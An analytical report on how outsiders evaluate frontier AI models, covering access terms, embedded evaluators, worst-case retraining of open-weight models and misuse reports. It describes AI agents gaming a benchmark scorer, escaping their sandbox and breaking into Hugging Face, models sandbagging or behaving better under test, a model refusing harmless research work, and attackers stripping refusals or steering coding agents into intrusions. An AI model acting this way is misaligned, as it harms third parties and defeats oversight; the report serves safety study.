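The developer first decides whom to invite and for what purpose. OpenAI uses outsiders in three ways. Some organisations design and run their own tests, others check OpenAI's methods, as the nonprofit METR did for a study of gpt-oss, and individual experts try the model on problems from their own field and fill in a survey. Only the organisations that design and run their own tests are doing outside evaluation in the full sense. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

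The evaluator then signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline payment. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results, but the hope of another contract may still influence an evaluator.

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators a version intended for the public. If it thinks a test requires more, it may supply checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, or a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request. The organisations that tested GPT-5's hacking and biological abilities had versions with and without safeguards. METR has said that OpenAI also gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions before the model's release in 2026. This kind of access removes the obstacle that stopped SaferAI's test of Opus 4.7. An evaluator with both versions can also send them the same requests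 and measure how much the safeguards reduce harmful answers, which no customer can do.

Outside evaluators often have little time with a closed model, but they can test downloaded weights for as long as they like. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 test runs, and an evaluator can complete 1,000 runs a week. She has a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in one week, and a 98% chance in four. Evaluators also need time to adapt their tests to the new model and repeat the ones that fail, and with three weeks or less they usually can't do much of either. Short deadlines therefore make closed models look safer.

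The developer also decides what information to give the evaluator. For GPT-5, OpenAI shared some of its own results and let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Reading it can reveal whether a model failed a task, refused it or deliberately did badly. Charnock and colleagues note that METR also obtained a formal statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The statement was useful because a contradiction would have suggested that METR had missed something, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

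The last step is publication review, in which OpenAI says it checks reports for confidential information and factual errors. Both checks are reasonable, since an evaluator can misunderstand a system it has had for a week, and a detailed report on a weak safeguard could help attackers. But the contract gives OpenAI more power than these purposes require. One excerpt permits noncommercial research publications only with OpenAI's prior written approval, and doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing.

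The same excerpt makes a version's outputs, and the evaluator's work based on them, confidential if the public still can't use that version on the planned publication date. OpenAI would almost never release a helpful-only model or an early checkpoint, so the evaluator's most informative results could stay confidential even after the finished model is on sale, unless OpenAI gives permission. The terms of the agreement are also confidential under a second excerpt. A third lifts most restrictions, except those on trade secrets, after two years, but few people will still be using the model by then.

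OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after its review, but it doesn't say how many reports it blocked or asked evaluators to change. If there is no outside report on some ability of a closed model, readers can't tell whether nobody tested it or somebody did and couldn't publish.

### Three levels of access

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers of the most powerful models meet their obligations under the AI Act, tells its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code says that this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but doesn't specify what each would involve. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to match the three phrases:

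| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Wording in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompt the model and read its answers and reasoning, including checkpoints and versions without safeguards | Hidden instructions, subjects covered in training, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
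| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune it on any data, see the probabilities of its words and see how filters respond | Also tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change its internal activity, and test the filters separately | Also the contents of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

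The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for significant increases in capability, and AL3 for the largest increases or when the decision to release a model depends on the results. The match with the Code is the paper's own interpretation, and it warns that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply with the Code. The Code itself treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

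Evaluators usually get less access than AL1, the lowest level, requires. Most can only prompt the model. They receive little technical information that they can verify, and they have days rather than weeks to do their tests. The evaluators of Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a quarter of the time that AL1 requires. Government institutes have had better access in some respects. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with the filters' internal scores, design details and known weaknesses. But Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outsiders had white-box access to a closed frontier model, and no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days. They relied on public information, so confidential exceptions may exist.

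A downloaded open-weight model doesn't fit neatly into one level of this scale. Anyone can inspect its internal activity and retrain it for as long as they like, which is AL3 access to the model. But the download often comes without even the information required for AL1, such as what the developer found in its own tests. Neither access to the model nor information about it makes up for lacking the other. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can only prompt a model will probably miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, even if they know everything about the training data. An evaluator who has the weights can't learn from them how the developer used the model internally or what its staff knew before releasing it.

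Brundage and colleagues focus more on how much confidence an audit of the whole company can justify than on access to a single model. They define four assurance levels. The first is the best of current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. But their ranking implies that even the best tests arranged with developers of closed models depend heavily on the developers' honesty.

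### Why developers limit access

Developers have serious reasons to be cautious about outside access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) explain the security risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and Google supported the project. They rate each kind of access by how much it would help someone steal a model, tamper with it, get past its safeguards or otherwise misuse it.

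Letting outsiders change a model's weights carries the most risk overall, since an attacker could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. Someone who can read the weights could steal an exact copy of the model. Even ordinary prompting carries some risk, because a competitor can train an imitation on large numbers of the model's answers. A company may have a good reason to withhold the word probabilities that Michaelov and colleagues want for research, because other researchers have used such probabilities to work out details of a closed model's design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

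The most relevant incident occurred in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of the other incidents that Hurel and colleagues cite did not involve evaluators, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They suggest specific safeguards rather than a general ban on deeper access. Evaluators would work in isolated computing environments, developers would log and review the sessions, and evaluators' credentials would expire automatically. An evaluator could then study a model's internal activity without being able to copy the model.

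Security seems a strong reason not to let evaluators take weights away, but a much weaker reason to give them one week instead of four. The main drawbacks of a longer test are the staff time it takes and a possible delay to the launch. Developers also often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who starts early may test something quite different from the final product. Security is a good reason to leave the details of an attack out of a report, but not to suppress the finding that the attack worked.

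### Selected users and trusted access

In 2026 some developers began to withhold their strongest models from ordinary customers, so outsiders could test less without an invitation. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and in June it gave the first access to Mythos 5 the same way. Anthropic said it had picked partners for whom a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Those criteria make sense for a programme meant to protect important software, but they exclude most academics and safety researchers, from whose findings the public would learn more about the model's hazards.

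OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let organisations apply to use models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity tasks, though the developer decides who qualifies. Such access could reduce the distortion caused by refusals, because an approved security firm would no longer have to switch to an open-weight model.

To apply for access in advance, an organization must also know that it will need it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face investigated with the open-weight GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

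### Evaluators inside the companies

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a limit of conventional invited tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before its release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how well those staff monitor it. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was already preparing to do embedded work, but the argument about timing is hard to dispute.

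In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like that of employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. At the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The accord's wording is much weaker than the two companies' pledges, because a signatory could meet it by hiring an auditor who has far less access than an employee.

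Both companies have since started, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic. OpenAI named four organisations a month later in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their own terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

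| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and test its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run; OpenAI intends a separate assessment of monitoring |
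| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal activity to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

These evaluators will see material that customers can't, such as training records, unreleased models and internal monitoring alerts. Goodfire's work would also give it a form of white-box access, which outsiders did not seem to have had to any closed frontier model in January.

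The rules on publication have improved too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions, whereas under the terms in the 2025 contract excerpts, readers might never have learned that anything was missing. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

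Still, this is less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz considers the pilot worthwhile but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

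Employees may hesitate to speak even when the rules allow it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. If he is right, the dismissals, whatever their reason, could limit what the embedded evaluators learn.

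Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a different concern, about the evaluator's independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Accenture is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two have had a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic would not pay these evaluators directly, but it would still choose them.

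It is too early to judge the results at OpenAI, because Apollo's four months would run until March 2027 even if it had started on the day of the announcement. The projects also focus on how models behave during training and internal use, so they will produce few scores that can be compared with tests of DeepSeek or GLM. If the projects go well, the public may learn more about failures inside OpenAI and Anthropic than about similar failures at companies that release open weights. Outsiders can't tell from a downloaded model how its developer's agents behaved during training, so this part of the hazard record could eventually make closed developers look worse.

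### The growing gap between insiders and outsiders

Some safety researchers argue that outsiders are nevertheless falling behind. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. When they release a model, they add safeguards that employees may not face. Some researchers have complained that Claude Fable 5 refused harmless work on small experimental models, though others did similar work without trouble. Rising prices, limits on use, and the lack of tools for retraining closed models could widen the gap.

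The effect of a delay depends on how fast models improve. If models' ability on some measure doubles every eight months and outsiders get each model four months late, the outsiders' best model always has about 71% of the ability of the insiders' best. If ability doubles every four months, the same delay leaves them with 50%. The gap stays the same in percentage terms as long as the delay and the growth rate are constant, so it widens only if progress accelerates, delays lengthen or restrictions tighten. The restricted releases of 2026 are evidence that restrictions are tightening.

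As models become more dangerous, companies will want systems that remain secure even if an employee is untrustworthy. Once these exist, companies could give outsiders deeper access at little extra risk, especially if there are few outsiders compared with staff. For now, access seems to be improving for a handful of organisations, such as METR and the government institutes, and getting worse for almost everyone else. Evidence about the strongest closed models may become deeper but come from fewer people, who are harder to check.

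### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

Open-weight developers have begun to arrange access too. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reports. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments first, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the closed models were tested through ordinary customer accounts, refusals may have lowered their scores.

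Two weeks is about ten business days, half of what the EU Code recommends but roughly twice what the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. During that time, Z.ai could choose its testers and set their terms, just as a closed developer can. Moonshot left a similar gap of eleven days between launching Kimi K3 and the date it had promised to release the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI tested the model during that gap.

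Staged release gives an open-weight model some of the benefits of an invited test, and the drawbacks last only until the weights are out. If Z.ai's partners missed or played down a danger, any competent laboratory could later show that they were wrong. Outsiders can't check an invited test of Mythos 5 this way unless Anthropic also gives them access.

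## Tests of open-weight models after their weights are altered

A laboratory can test the GLM-5.3 files that Z.ai published, but attackers can retrain the model before using it. They can train it until it stops refusing requests, or train it further on the kind of work they want done, which may make it better at that work. Tests of the released version don't measure the effects of either kind of retraining.

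Testing only the unaltered model gives a lower bound on the hazard, because an attacker can use the model as released or alter it in ways that may be more dangerous. UK AISI argues that testing inputs and outputs is useful but can't assess the risks of modified models, and that auditors need full access to estimate the worst case. CAISI, which didn't test altered copies of GLM-5.2, called its safeguard results a lower bound.

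For refusals, the true figure can be very far from the bound. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release, so an attacker can download one instead of making it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study of terrorist misuse, found almost no guardrails on altered open-weight models. *Kimi K2.5*, an automated summary of a safety study by several universities and research groups, describes a tester who cut Kimi K2.5's refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing while preserving its main capabilities. An automated summary is a weak source for exact figures, but the result fits the other evidence.

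A refusal rate measured at release helps predict what casual users can get a model to do, but it is almost no help with determined users, who can retrain the model. Retraining may add little to capability scores, however, if the model already attempts every task in the test and its developer has trained it hard for that kind of work.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much more capable retraining could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement,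 the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area.

The researchers wanted to know whether the altered model would exceed what people could already get from other models, and how much this kind of effort would improve it. The answers helped OpenAI judge whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

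Retraining had a large effect in biology. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline. The altered version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

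Retraining gpt-oss on hacking improved its performance very little. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. None of the models completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which training on hacking did not fix.

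Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

### Unequal treatment of the comparison models

The models in the study did not all receive the same treatment:

| Model | Refusals | Extra training for the study |
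|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, altered | Removed | Yes, in biology or hacking |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking (open-weight, biology only) | Left in, but bypassed through prompting where necessary | No |
| o3 (closed), biology tests | Version without refusals | None reported |
| o3 (closed), hacking tests | Public version, which refused 0.7% of the time | None reported |

OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to retrain every rival, and acknowledged that it was therefore underestimating the worst case for the other open-weight models. This can change which model scores higher. In a hypothetical case, gpt-oss scores 50, a rival scores 55, and retraining adds 10 points to either. Retraining only gpt-oss would put it 5 points ahead, even though it would trail by 5 if both were retrained.

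This error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its open-weight rivals than it is, so correcting it would strengthen the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little danger. It also means that the published worst-case scores cover only gpt-oss, whose developer ran the test, while competitors' models have only the lower scores of their released versions, so ranking the models by these scores penalises the developer that looked hardest for danger.

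Using o3 without refusals has the opposite effect. Wallace and colleagues treated this version as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the public o3 by using jailbreaks or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. If real attackers got less than that, the closed baseline was too high, and gpt-oss added more to their capabilities than the comparison suggests. The study supports the claim that the altered gpt-oss was no more capable overall than o3 without refusals, but it doesn't establish that gpt-oss was no more useful to a criminal than an ordinary o3 account.

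Judging each release only by what it adds can miss gains that accumulate across releases. If ten successive open-weight models each beat the previous one by 3 points, every release looks marginal, but together they raise the available capability by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this concern themselves and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

That level has risen considerably since the study. In November 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a successor to one of the three open-weight rivals, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed in 2026. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 on par overall with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so the best open-weight models have almost certainly passed o3. Nobody can now defend a new open-weight release by arguing that its worst case stays below o3.

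GLM-5.3 also differs from gpt-oss because its developer had already done more of the relevant training. Axios reports that Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. An attacker who repeated this training might gain little, so GLM-5.3's published hacking scores could be closer to its worst case than a general-purpose model's scores would be. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned after the launch that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He runs a competitor, but his concern follows from the reasoning OpenAI applied to its own model. Z.ai's two weeks of testing with selected partners could address this concern only if someone also tested retrained versions.

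### METR's review of the methods

OpenAI invited outside assessors to review its gpt-oss experiments but not to repeat them. It said the work needed infrastructure and technical expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have, so independent experiments probably wouldn't have revealed the worst case. This argument is reasonable for the training but weaker for the testing, because once OpenAI had made the altered model, an outsider with suitable tests could have examined it using far fewer resources. OpenAI did arrange some tests of this kind with SecureBio.

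METR, one of the reviewers, worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The material METR first received included an early draft of the study, with preliminary results from another OpenAI model, o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after the reviewers had commented, so their comments could still influence the method.

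METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as highly urgent. It asked OpenAI to:

- check the reliability of a test of errors in laboratory protocols
- make the biology training more relevant to that test
- show how scores change when the model gets more computing time
- state what resources the imagined attacker has
- separate refusals from real inability
- publish clear criteria for rating a model "High"

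The reliability check led OpenAI to rerun every model on a corrected version of the test, because an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to 8. METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, about the criteria, only partly addressed.

The missing criteria matter because much of the study's reassurance depends on o3 being below "High". METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, missing it only on the protocol test. A rule that required a model to beat experts on three tests would have rated o3 "High". OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them, so outsiders can check whether gpt-oss scores below o3 but not whether o3's rating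 was right.

During publication review, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published study, because it considers drafts confidential. The reference was in METR's discussion of how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria, the one urgent recommendation that remained partly unmet. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and it told readers about the removal, which is much better than removing the passage silently. But readers still can't learn what changed between the draft and the published study, even with access to the model's weights.

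### Worst-case tests of closed models

Anyone may run a worst-case test on downloaded weights, but few organisations could afford one on OpenAI's scale. The gpt-oss results suggest that a university group could have found much of what OpenAI found by testing only a version without refusals. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web access, and the expensive training barely improved hacking performance. A cheaper test may reveal less about a model that had less training before release, because an attacker would have more room to improve it.

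Only the developer of a closed model can freely alter its weights and test the result. Some customers can retrain closed models through a developer's service, but the developer can screen their training data and add examples that reinforce safe behaviour, according to *Public Safety*, a report from the NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency. Because of these precautions, which don't reliably work on downloaded weights, a test run through such a service doesn't cover the worst case.

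Developers can narrow the gap by giving evaluators a version without safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied a variant with no filters or trained refusals. One test measured whether an AI agent could get around the screening that DNA suppliers use. The version with safeguards refused the task. The variant without them did better than any model SecureBio had previously tested, though the method it found was already known and would be inconvenient in practice.

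The guarded GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of a separate set of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. Because its safeguards were far from complete, the capability behind them is relevant to the public. But evaluators often have only brief access to unguarded variants. SecureBio had the earlier GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026, with only the developer's biological filters switched off. Testing an unguarded variant also doesn't show how much it could improve with further training, which was half of the question OpenAI asked about gpt-oss.

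What a closed model can do without its safeguards would matter even if those safeguards worked perfectly, because somebody could steal the weights. In a report on securing model weights, RAND warns that doing so will become more important as models become more capable. The filters on the developer's servers would not apply to a stolen copy, and a thief who published the weights would in effect turn the closed model into an open-weight one.

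Whether an altered open-weight model appears more dangerous than a closed model can depend on whether the comparison includes the closed model's safeguards. For a rough calculation, let the closed model score *U* on a dangerous task without safeguards and *G* with them, and let *p* be the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards completely. The attacker's expected score is *pU* + (1 − *p*)*G*. If *U* is 80, *G* is 10 and *p* is 20%, the expected score is 24, so an altered open-weight model that scores 50 is more dangerous, even though the closed model scores much higher without safeguards. The two are equally dangerous when *p* is about 57%.

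Worst-case tests of open-weight models therefore make the comparison fairer only if readers consider the results alongside the closed model's guarded and unguarded scores and an estimate of *p*. Using only the guarded score assumes that *p* is zero, and using only the unguarded score assumes that it is 100%.

At present, the lack of worst-case tests probably does more to make open-weight models look safe than the tests do to make them look dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found reports of such tests for only one of ten widely downloaded model families of 2025, and most families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed met none of their broader criteria. Where no outsider has run the missing tests, the published refusal rates cover only the unaltered model, whereas a serious attacker would use an altered one.

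### What evaluators still lack

*Open Technical Problems*, a research agenda by Casper and his co-authors, explains why outsiders can't easily fill the gap even when they can afford the computing. Two recent sets of testing tools cover several ways of altering a model, but neither covers them all. Most research concerns retraining, although compressing a model, merging it with another or editing parts of it can also weaken its safety. A safeguard that survives one kind of change may fail against another. Testing every combination would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which tests an evaluator can safely skip.

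Results also depend heavily on how skilfully the tester alters the model. A failed attempt may mean that the safeguard is strong or that the tester chose a poor method. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand retraining on thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguards, even the best have failed after several hundred training steps. Although the number of examples and the number of training steps are different measures, the gap is a good reason to have outsiders check developers' own tests of tamper resistance.

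Casper and his co-authors note that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith researchers, and even use legal terms or technical barriers that discourage tests of their safeguards. A university usually has to follow a licence that a malicious user can ignore.

Evaluators also lack an agreed measure of the effort an alteration takes. Different studies count training steps, the amount of text, computing time or labour, which makes their results hard to compare. Money might serve as a common unit for open-weight and closed models. FAR.AI already estimates the cost of finding an attack on a closed service, and in the Kimi K2.5 experiment, removing most refusals cost less than $500. But these costs are not fully comparable, because an attack on a closed service may work only until the operator blocks it, whereas an altered copy of an open-weight model remains usable.

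## Reports of misuse and incidents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of attackers it calls GTG-1002. The group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Some of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts, and it publicly disclosed the campaign on November 13 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

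A test estimates what a model could do for an attacker, while this case is evidence that attackers did get help from a commercial product. Anthropic could describe the attackers' requests because it monitors its own service. Developers cannot monitor self-hosted models this way, so reports from actual use tend to make closed models look worse.

### Developers' threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. One actor, whom it links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the actor's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. The actor also hijacked hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach particular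 travellers. Microsoft had described the Wi-Fi method in July 2026, so part of the case has support from outside Anthropic.

Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to leak it unless paid. One of them took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider. In another intrusion, an attacker stole a key that gives software access to an AI service and used it against other organisations for roughly three weeks. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer, so even the operator of a closed service can take a while to notice misuse.

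Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training a new model on another model's answers). It credits the models' safeguards with limiting harmful hacking. But Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos, so fewer attackers could have tried it.

In a separate study of hacking techniques, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified them. The number of accounts caught and banned depends on how hard Anthropic looked as well as on how many people were misusing Claude.

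OpenAI counts networks rather than accounts, and it disrupted and reported more than 40 of them between February 2024 and October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its later reports describe single campaigns in more detail. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed Israeli think tank with a website full of copied academic work. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

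An operation that OpenAI disclosed on October 8, 2026 had more effect. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Politicians in several countries commented on its material. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved. OpenAI had read internal reports that the operators wrote with ChatGPT, but it could not confirm everything in them. Logs are good evidence of what somebody asked a model to do but weaker evidence of what happened afterwards, and these operators had asked ChatGPT to find events for which they could falsely take credit.

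A closed developer's misuse reports cover only its own models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a Russian influence operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that actors may use different models at different stages of their work. If one stage involves an open-weight model, a closed developer may see only the harmless-looking part of the work, or may publish the case as misuse of its own model alone.

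Google has a wider view because it also investigates break-ins for clients. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May by Google Threat Intelligence Group, draws on investigations by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, activity in Gemini and the group's own research. It describes the first time Google found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a previously unknown flaw) that Google believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this. Investigators who start from an attack can find misuse of any company's model, but they have to infer the role of AI from what the attacker left behind.

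### Closed models that reached real systems

Between April and July 2026, several closed models attacked real organisations although nobody had asked them to. All the attacks happened during hacking tests in which the testers had switched off some safeguards.

The largest incident began at OpenAI, which was testing models internally on a published hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Its agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they reached the internet through a flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

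Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about different activity led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On July 20, it found that they held credentials Hugging Face had replaced after the attack. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the package server. OpenAI repaired some of the damage and restarted its hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)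 reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them, which shows that an operator can have extensive logs and still not recognise an incident.

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents were looking for a way to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

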